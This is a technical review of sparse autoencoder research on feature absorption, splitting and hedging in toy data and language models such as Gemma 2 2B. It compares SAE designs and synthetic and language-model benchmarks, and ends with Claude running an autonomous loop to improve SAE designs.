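One response is to keep features independent and avoid choosing a structure. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, but they list this as a limitation and say that how to add correlations "without arbitrary assumptions" is an open question. They defend the simple data by arguing that most of the SAEs failed even on it, so more realistic data would only be harder.

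Independence is simpler to describe than a random correlation matrix, but it is still an assumption that every correlation between features is zero, and there is good evidence that this is wrong for language models. The assumption is useful for isolating one cause, as in the tests of frequency. But it skews tests of how well an SAE will work on real activations, because it removes nearly all the incentive for absorption.

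Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead treat performance on structured data as a minimum standard, because they expect a method that fails on planted features to fail on a real model too. On this view, the settings only have to produce a test that any good method should pass. They don't have to be exactly right, because passing isn't meant to prove that a method works on language models.

This argument works if real activations are at least as hard as the synthetic ones. In some respects they almost certainly are, because every planted feature in SynthSAEBench has one fixed direction, and its activations contain no noise or multi-dimensional features such as circles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a best-case scenario for SAEs.

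In other respects, the benchmark could be harder than a language model. All of its parent–child pairs are strictly nested, and all siblings exclude each other. Nobody has shown that a parent feature in a language model fires every time its child does, and even occasional exceptions made absorption milder in the small experiments. If real features are less strictly nested, a method could do badly on the benchmark because of absorption and still work reasonably well on a language model. The planted directions are also nearly random, whereas small networks learn directions that suit the correlations in their data.

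More realistic data also aren't always harder, as the experiments with unequal frequencies showed. BatchTopK recovered almost none of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common, independent features. On SynthSAEBench, which adds nesting and correlation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 between matched latents and features. The added structure doesn't explain the better result, since the two teams trained their SAEs differently and the benchmark is less crowded. Still, failing a simple test doesn't guarantee failure on a more structured one.

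Even with fixed data, a benchmark can produce opposite rankings if researchers don't agree on the SAE's width, L0 and training procedure. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and the Matryoshka design, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found to be the best, came last. Korznikov and colleagues averaged each feature's best cosine similarity over all 16,384 features, and their top score was 0.83. With the recommended 4,096 latents, there are four features per latent, and a latent midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. Their best SAE must therefore have been much wider than recommended, so the two teams can't have followed the same procedure.

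One can also tune a generator until SAEs trained on its data behave like SAEs trained on a language model, as Conjecture's researchers planned to do. This doesn't require knowing the language model's true features, because one can compare measures such as how many latents stop firing (become "dead") or how similar SAEs of different widths are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU SAEs with default settings had similar numbers of dead latents on their benchmark and on GPT-2 small. However, quite different generators might match equally well. The number of dead latents also depends heavily on the SAE's initialization, and changing the initial threshold and the initial length of the latents' directions removed most of them.

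A more cautious approach is to vary the uncertain settings and keep only the conclusions that hold across all of them. SynthSAEBench's ablations do this for the ranking of SAE designs, which stayed broadly the same when the hierarchy became deeper or the magnitudes more variable. But because the ranking hardly changes, it can't help researchers work out which settings are realistic. The ablations also don't test the most important cases, which are strong correlations, very rare features and no hierarchy.

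Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude from the benchmark that the bottleneck is in SAE architectures and training rather than in the assumption that features are linear. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when every feature is linear, so an SAE's failure on a language model doesn't prove that the model has nonlinear features. But the results don't show that features in language models are linear, and nonlinear features could also contribute to an SAE's failure there.

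## Feature absorption and splitting measured in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using the first letters of words. For example, a "starts with S" feature would be the parent of any feature for "short" or "snake". There are 26 such parents, one for each letter, and the correct label for every word is known.

The model must also represent the first letter. To check this, they gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt listing several words with their first letters and ending with a new word. The model usually continued with the right letter. They also trained a probe to read the letter from the activation at the new word, and tested the probe on words left out of its training.

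For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out. They did this for the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Some of the latents were good detectors, but no SAE matched the probe's average F1. As in SynthSAEBench, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher recall but lower precision.

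Low recall has several possible causes, so identifying absorption requires examining the SAE's activations on the words that the latent misses.

### The word "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can spell it.

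Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. That direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length of what latent 1085 adds. Absorption in a real SAE can therefore be much harder to see in the decoder than in the toy example, where complete absorption gave the child's latent a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent.

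To find out whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues ablated one latent at a time (set it to zero) and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and found that ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the "starts with S" component and not on anything else the latent represents about "short".

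The model's behaviour also provides evidence that activations alone couldn't in the toy example of "animal" and "dog". Its answer for "short" depends on a direction that also identifies other words starting with S, which suggests that the parent feature is present along with its child. However, the prompt asks for first letters, which may strengthen the spelling information compared with ordinary text.

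### Splitting

Some of a latent's misses follow a simple rule, such as capitalization. An SAE at layer 0 has two latents that match the "starts with L" probe, one for words with a lowercase l (7112) and one for words with a capital L (7657). Together they cover most of the words that start with L, and each is easy to describe.

Chanin and colleagues trace feature splitting to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023), which described how SAEs of different widths and sparsities learn latents at different levels of detail. Wider SAEs often learn more specific latents. For example, latents for algebra and geometry might replace a single latent for mathematics. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the specific latents together cover the same inputs as the broad one, with almost no overlap between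 them. In absorption, the broad latent has a gap in the inputs it covers.

Chanin and colleagues detected splitting with sparse probes, linear classifiers that read only $k$ latents. For L, allowing a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, F1 hardly changed after the first latent. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, and reported that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 works well. By this measure, splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

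The threshold also determines whether a case is classed as splitting or absorption. A latent for a single word usually adds too little to F1 to count as a split, so its word can count as an exception. If a parent has only a few children, each child's latent may pass the threshold, and the same behaviour would be called splitting.

### The absorption rate

The absorption rate extends the "short" experiment to many words. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues:

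1. used sparse probes to choose the main latents, including any splits;
2. found words that the full probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired, sampling 200 if there were more;
3. estimated the effect of ablating each active latent on those words;
4. counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's.

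The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. Suppose the probe gets 1,000 S words right, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those meet the last condition. The latents' recall on these words is then 85% and the absorption rate is 6%, which leaves the other 90 misses unexplained.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples. The similarity threshold is weak, because about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass it, and they use it only to avoid unnecessary ablations. The required lead of 1.0 mostly determines which cases pass, and they report that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should work equally well.

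They found absorption in every SAE they tested. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. It varied greatly between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in L1 SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption is therefore not specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design of Gemma Scope.

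Both trends fit the toy explanation. A narrow SAE without a latent for "short" can't absorb the "starts with S" direction into that latent. Absorption also lets an SAE represent a token with one fewer active latent, which helps more when L0 is lower.

The rate probably understates how much absorption occurs, because it leaves out words on which two latents share the parent's direction and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. In the toy data, a parent's latent with a value of 0.22 instead of 1.00 would not have counted as absorption. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect. Absorption may continue in later layers, but this test couldn't detect it.

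### A version for all layers

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, changed the measure so that it works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. *A is for Absorption* had already outlined how to do this. Instead of ablating latents, one calculates how much of the activation's component along the probe direction each latent supplies. If $a$ is the activation, $u$ the probe direction and $z_j d_j$ what latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction, that share is

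$$\frac{z_j\,\langle d_j,u\rangle}{\langle a,u\rangle}.$$

The test counts absorption when the main latents supply too little and other latents supply a large share. It is faster than ablation but, unlike ablation, doesn't show that the model uses what those other latents supply.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption again increased with width and decreased with L0. The increase with width was slight for Matryoshka SAEs and clearer for the others. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so each latent in the wider ones was probably trained on fewer examples. Some of the increase could therefore come from insufficient training.

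On the much smaller Pythia-160M, measures based on labelled concepts gave substantially different results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less well. If a model doesn't represent the parent feature reliably, the test can't show whether an SAE has absorbed it.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody has a comparable list of labelled cases for hedging, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an effect that hedging should have on the decoder. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same extra tokens.

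Let $\delta_i$ be the difference in old latent $i$'s decoder direction between the two SAEs. The hedging degree is

$$h=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\|-\|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. The second term is needed because even a change in a random direction would partly lie in the new latents' space. With 64 latents in 2,304 dimensions, about a sixth of its length would. The measure uses the decoder because absorption would change only the encoder direction of an old parent latent.

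The hedging degree on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fell steeply as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was especially high at 4,096 latents and below, and it was above zero for every SAE. L0 and layer had much less effect. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages latents from mixing positively correlated features, as it did in the toy experiments.

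But the formula may exaggerate the effect of width. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE with 128 latents 50% wider, but one with 65,536 only 0.1% wider. Most old latents in the wide SAE are probably unrelated to the new ones, so the average would be low even if a few old latents hedged badly. The fall with width agrees with the toy result that hedging is worse in narrow SAEs, but its size is hard to interpret.

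In one example of what the measure seems to detect, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire where HTML includes CSS files, which set a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to such files. Since "rel" can also link to other kinds of files, it looks like the parent and the new latent's feature like the child.

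### Other concepts and a larger model

A word's first letter is an unusual parent feature because it has very many children and little connection to meaning. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tested ten families of concepts on ordinary text, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals. A word such as "Monday" should activate a general weekday feature as well as its own. The table gives the results for two common SAE designs with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

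| SAE | L0 | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 60 | 11.6% | 22.0% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| TopK | 120 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| TopK | 240 | 23.1% | 17.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 48.8% | 30.0% |
| BatchTopK | 120 | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 32.4% | 28.1% | 65.9% | 27.2% |

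"Full" is the share of cases in which all the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction. "Mean" measures how much of the direction other latents supply, and includes partial absorption.

Mean absorption was much higher for the families than for first letters, probably because each family has only 4 to 16 members. If every weekday has its own latent, those seven latents can cover every case where a general weekday feature would fire, so the general latent never fires. The exact percentages are uncertain, since mean family absorption for the TopK SAE with an L0 of 120 had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three training runs.

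The scores also depend heavily on the definitions. For first letters at an L0 of 60, the mean is lower than the full score, even though it includes partial cases. This is probably because the mean counts only latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, while the full score accepts 0.025. In Gemma, most absorbing latents had similarities between about 0.05 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 would have excluded many of them.

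In these GPT-2 small SAEs, mean absorption increased with L0, the opposite of the trend in Gemma, and width had no consistent effect on first-letter absorption. When more latents are active, more of them may each contribute a little of the probe direction, which would raise a score that sums over several latents. Model size may also matter, since GPT-2 small is about the size of Pythia-160M, where the patterns already differed from Gemma's. The evidence that absorption increases as L0 falls is therefore strong only for some models and measures.

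Dalili and Mahdavi also tested a published SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger model than any of those above. Mean first-letter absorption was 66.1% and full absorption 17.0%. This is good evidence that absorption isn't confined to very small models, but it doesn't show how absorption changes with model size, because the SAE also had a different design and an L0 of 285.

### Splitting without nested features

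Dalili and Mahdavi offer another explanation for splitting. If a feature such as the month forms a circle, an SAE that uses one latent at a time has to cover it with separate directions. They prove that if fewer latents can fire for a feature than it has dimensions, the number of latents needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

If only one latent can fire at a time, an SAE needs 32 latents to reconstruct each point on a circle to within 10% of that point's length. If two can fire at once, three latents can reconstruct every point perfectly. In the Mistral SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months. This kind of splitting doesn't require parent or child features, so a split latent in a language model is weak evidence that the underlying features form a hierarchy. However, this argument applies only if the points are spread along the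 circle. If the months form twelve tight clusters, as weekdays formed seven in Llama 3.1 8B, twelve latents would cover them.

Few concepts have labels, so it would be useful to find parent and child features without them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that we get false pairs if we call one latent the child of another just because it fires only when the other does. In one of the paper's SAEs on GPT-2 small, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so this test would make the party latent a child of the time latent. A latent that was active on 20% of tokens appeared to be the parent of many unrelated ones.

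*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that most of the containment relations it found between latents weren't cases of a general concept including a specific one. In one group of 916 relations, it classed 99.6% as predictive, meaning one latent helps predict where the other fires. It counted a relation as a general concept including a specific one only if the two latents shared at least half of their top eight examples. This test may be too strict, because a general latent with dozens of children could easily share none of its top eight with a particular child.

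A search based on which latents fire together would also miss the pairs most affected by absorption, because their latents no longer do so. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that both complete and partial absorption damaged the hierarchies they extracted from SAEs trained on visual data.

### An error or an efficient code?

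Chanin and colleagues say that feature splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because the split latents are easy to identify, and separate latents for capital and lowercase letters may even be more useful than a single latent for both. In their later work on hedging, however, they count splitting against an SAE, because they would like the SAE to represent the general concept as well.

One can make a similar case for absorption. The SAE reconstructs "short" with one latent instead of two and loses no information, because "short" always implies "starts with S". Someone who knows the decoder directions can recover the parent feature by adding up the contributions of all the active latents. Chanin and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might discover hierarchies by using the asymmetry that absorption creates between encoder and decoder.

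This defence works for someone who uses the whole SAE, but much of the appeal of SAEs is that people can interpret one latent at a time. A researcher who looked at the strongest examples for latent 6510 would reasonably conclude that it detects words starting with S, because those examples wouldn't show that it doesn't activate on "short". The researcher can discover the rule behind exceptions caused by splitting, but exceptions caused by absorption depend on which specific latents the SAE happened to learn.

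The mistake is harmless for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues worry more about latents that people might use to detect bias or deception, where the missed cases could be the important ones. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids the problem, but only for properties that someone has already thought to label.

Absorption may also make interventions less reliable. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma predicted by switching off the main latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a different one. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked on average, but it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. They didn't test whether absorption caused the failures, but it would produce this pattern, since switching off latent 6510 can't remove the "starts with S" direction that latent 1085 supplies.

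## Methods designed on nested toy data and their results on language models

Researchers can use nested toy data to produce absorption on purpose and test remedies for it. Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs both recovered nested features in small toy datasets where ordinary SAEs showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE again had much less absorption than an ordinary SAE, but the Matching Pursuit SAE had more.

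### Making the general latents work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of group sizes, the largest of which is the SAE's full width. A group of size $m$ consists of the first $m$ latents, so each group contains all the smaller ones, like Russian nesting dolls. Every group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

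$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{j\le m}z_j\,d_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

Training also needs one of the usual ways of enforcing sparsity, such as an L1 penalty on each group.

To see why this discourages absorption, take the earlier nested pair, with a parent on 25% of samples and a child on 5%. Suppose the parent's latent is in a small group and the child's latent is outside it. With complete absorption, the parent's latent is silent whenever the child fires, so the small group outputs nothing on those samples, and its squared error there rises from 1 to 2. In the family of solutions from the absorption proof, the part of the loss that depends on the degree of absorption $\delta$ is

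$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2-2\lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta=\lambda$. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) In an ordinary SAE, any positive penalty favours complete absorption. Here a small penalty favours almost none, even though the child never fires alone.

The protection depends on a group boundary falling between the two latents. In their toy experiment, Bussmann and colleagues drew new group sizes at random for every batch, so a boundary would sometimes fall between almost any two latents. For Gemma, they used five fixed sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536, because these scored slightly better. With these fixed sizes, absorption still lowers the loss when the parent and child are both among the first 2,048 latents.

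The toy data had 20 features arranged in a tree, in 20 dimensions, with an average of 1.23 active per sample. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed the expected absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing when a child feature was present, and each latent pointed almost exactly along one of the 20 features.

Bussmann and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a small transformer trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for particular names and still had a general one that fired on all of them.

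The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 65,536 latents. The table gives results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so the nested loss probably caused the difference. It also made training about 50% slower. Explained variance was slightly lower with the nested loss, as one would expect if absorption had been helping the ordinary SAE reconstruct activations with few latents.

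Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs also clearly beat all six other designs on two SAEBench tests that switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the nurses are women, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the probe for that class without harming the probes for other classes.

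However, learning the right general latents doesn't make an SAE reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful features.

### The cost of narrow groups

The calculation above kept the parent's decoder direction fixed, but during training a small group can also reduce its error by adding some of the child feature to the parent's latent. This is called hedging. Each inner group is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge the most. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

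On the toy data, their remedy was to give the inner group's loss a lower weight. They tried the same on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full SAE's loss had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was the next larger group's weight times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. At 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest group are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1.

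Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either extreme on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a labelled concept. Absorption also stayed low, but SCR improved with higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and couldn't explain why the results differed.

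This is weaker support for the toy result than the absorption scores were for the nested loss. The toy experiment predicted that an intermediate weight would be best, and several scores are consistent with that. None of them measures hedging directly, though, and an intermediate weight could be best for other reasons, such as leaving more of the training signal for the full SAE.

### Choosing latents one at a time

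Matching pursuit is an old signal-processing algorithm that builds a reconstruction step by step. Costa, Fel and colleagues turned it into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). With decoder directions of length one, it starts with the residual $r_0=x$ and repeats two steps:

1. find the latent $j$ whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual $r_t$;
2. subtract its contribution, so that $r_{t+1}=r_t-\langle d_j,r_t\rangle\,d_j$.

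The remainder after each step is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. Costa and colleagues thought this would suit hierarchies because Park and colleagues had found parent and child concepts to be orthogonal. Features on the same level of a hierarchy may still overlap, a pattern they call conditional orthogonality.

The researchers tested Matching Pursuit SAEs on a version of Bussmann and colleagues' tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Features on different levels were perpendicular, and the researchers varied how similar the directions of siblings were. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs but made siblings point away from one another. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered every feature and its values exactly at sibling similarities of 0 and 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. At 0.9, it kept the levels of the hierarchy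 apart but lost the similarity between siblings.

The comparison favoured Matching Pursuit in one respect. Costa and colleagues trained the other SAEs to match the true L0 of 1.36, but let Matching Pursuit run until the residual was tiny or it stopped selecting new latents. Using an extra latent therefore carried no penalty for Matching Pursuit, so absorption offered little benefit.

Matching Pursuit makes absorption easy when the number of steps is limited. Here is an example that isn't in the paper. Suppose the parent's latent points along $f_P$ and the child's latent points along $(f_P+f_C)/\sqrt2$. On a sample with both features, the inner products are 1 and 1.41, so the algorithm chooses the child's latent, which leaves no residual. On a sample with only the parent, they are 1 and 0.71, so it chooses the parent's latent. Each sample takes one step, whereas a sample with both features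 would take two if the latents matched the planted directions. Matching Pursuit keeps the parent's latent inactive automatically by subtracting the child's latent first, while an ordinary SAE has to learn a negative encoder weight to do so.

Costa and colleagues mainly studied vision models, where Matching Pursuit explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Its latents overlapped more overall, but those it chose for the same input overlapped less. The researchers also found this pattern in a small language model, and interpret it as conditional orthogonality. Absorption would produce the same pattern, since the two latents in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and never fire together.

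On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor F1 and MCC. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction. The tree of 20 features couldn't have revealed this problem because it had as many dimensions as features, and the researchers had put in all the overlaps themselves.

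Results on a language model were similar. In the forum post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained three such SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but did noticeably worse at sparse probing on over 140 datasets and had much more absorption. Two of the three stopped when the residual was small enough, as in the toy experiment, so a fixed number of steps can't be the only reason for the absorption. Chanin warns that the analysis isn't rigorous. The SAEs without a fixed number of steps took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE.

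### Building the tree into the SAE

A Tree SAE explicitly assigns parents to latents. Cao and colleagues motivate it with false parent–child pairs in SAEs trained on a language model, not with toy data, but it addresses the same failure. It arranges latents in layers, and a latent in a higher layer can have a parent in any lower one. If the parent is inactive, the SAE sets the child to zero. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss trains the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on to reconstruct the activation.

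Nobody knows in advance how many children each latent should have, so the training algorithm changes the assignments as it runs. For each possible parent, it adds up the loss on the samples where that parent fires. A high total means that the parent fires often or that the reconstruction is poor when it does, so more children could help. The algorithm then moves latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents with high totals.

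The rule prevents a child latent from completely absorbing its assigned parent, because the child can't fire when the parent is inactive. But each latent has only one parent. A latent for "short" could have "starts with S" or "adjective" as its parent, and neither contains the other. If the SAE assigned "adjective", the latent for "short" could still absorb "starts with S". SynthSAEBench wouldn't expose this weakness, since its features also have at most one parent.

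Cao and colleagues report that, at an L0 of 80, a four-layer Tree SAE did as well as or better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and predicting text from the reconstruction. It also had a lower error rate for parent–child pairs. On most of the other measures, it performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which suggests that the loss they share may account for much of the Tree SAE's performance.

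The pair score needs more caution because Cao and colleagues designed it together with the Tree SAE. For a pair to count, the child must fire only when the parent does, and both decoder directions must be similar to a third direction that represents the child concept, estimated with a probe trained to detect the child's latent. The SAE's loss encourages this similarity, so a good score partly shows that training worked.

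An SAE with perfect latents can also fail the test, depending on how one trains the probe. In the nested toy pair, the samples lie at 0, $f_P$ and $f_P+f_C$. The probe that separates the child's samples from the rest by the widest margin points along $f_C$, at right angles to the parent, so the SAE would fail. A strongly regularised probe would include some of the parent's direction, and the pair could pass.

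### Do the synthetic and language-model rankings agree?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, partly because SAE designs rank similarly on both. The table shows three designs that rank in the same order on SynthSAEBench and in Chanin's comparison on Gemma, with 1 the best.

| | Explained variance, synthetic | F1 and MCC, synthetic | Explained variance, Gemma | Absorption, Gemma |
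| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| BatchTopK | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching Pursuit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

JumpReLU SAEs were close to BatchTopK on the synthetic data, and researchers consider both among the best designs for language models. Explained variance ranks the designs in the wrong order in both settings, which is the most useful agreement between them. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would pick Matching Pursuit.

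But three designs can be ranked in only six ways, so a match isn't very surprising. The language-model results also predate SynthSAEBench, which appeared in 2026. Bussmann and colleagues published theirs in March 2025, and Chanin had already tested Matching Pursuit. The benchmark therefore reproduced known results, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same synthetic data, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. They kept the training settings from their experiments with independent features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs to the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues also tested TopK, which isn't in the benchmark's published comparison. No published result rules out TopK ranking near the top there too.

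The Matryoshka SAE's near-total failure on equally common, independent features is less relevant, because such data contain no parent features for the nested loss to protect. The nested loss probably didn't cause the failure, since the BatchTopK SAE on which Korznikov and colleagues based their Matryoshka SAE also failed.

### How reliable are the language-model scores?

A ranking on SAEBench is useful only if its scores measure quality and differ by more than chance. Chanin (2026) tested both conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The first experiment scored one published Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that one could trust at the 95% level.

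| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents switched off | 0.345 | 0.039 |

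For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 latents switched off, a standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. Falling scores alone don't prove that a metric is bad, since SAEs in toy experiments sometimes moved away from the correct features during training. But on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, SCR with many latents switched off was negatively correlated with how well SAEs had recovered those features. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

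The other scores could distinguish very different designs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant won in each of the three sets of runs, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner mostly by luck.

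These findings weaken the SCR and TPP evidence for Matryoshka SAEs more than the rest, and their large lead on those scores now means little. The TPP result also no longer supports a multiplier of 0.75, and its unexplained disagreement with the SCR result is less puzzling if neither score is sound. Averaging over ten runs reduces noise but doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

The audit didn't cover absorption because Chanin regards it as a test for one fault, not a measure of general quality. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large and is the change expected from the toy data. This drop is still the best evidence that a design tested on nested toy data improved SAEs on a language model.

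Using the two benchmarks to support each other is somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite agreement with SAEBench as evidence that their synthetic data are realistic, and the audit then uses the synthetic data to judge SAEBench. The repeated scoring and the training curves avoid this problem because they use only SAEs trained on language models.

### An automated search on one synthetic model

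SynthSAEBench runs quickly and has little noise, so an AI system can use it to search for better designs. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop where it proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, about the same as the labelled probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

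The final design was a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

- It starts with a larger $k$ and lowers it steadily during training.
- The loss of an intermediate group no longer changes the latents of smaller groups, although the full SAE's loss still does.
- Before forming the groups, it sorts latents by how often they fire.
- Samples with a high loss count slightly more.
- The encoder corrects its first answer once.

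Claude took the last idea from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. The SAE encodes the activation as usual, subtracts the reconstruction from it, and passes the remainder through the encoder. It adds 0.3 times the result to the original readings and chooses the active latents again. This helps when features overlap, because the second pass can lower a reading that was high only because of interference. More than three corrections made recovery worse but raised explained variance, much as Matching Pursuit did.

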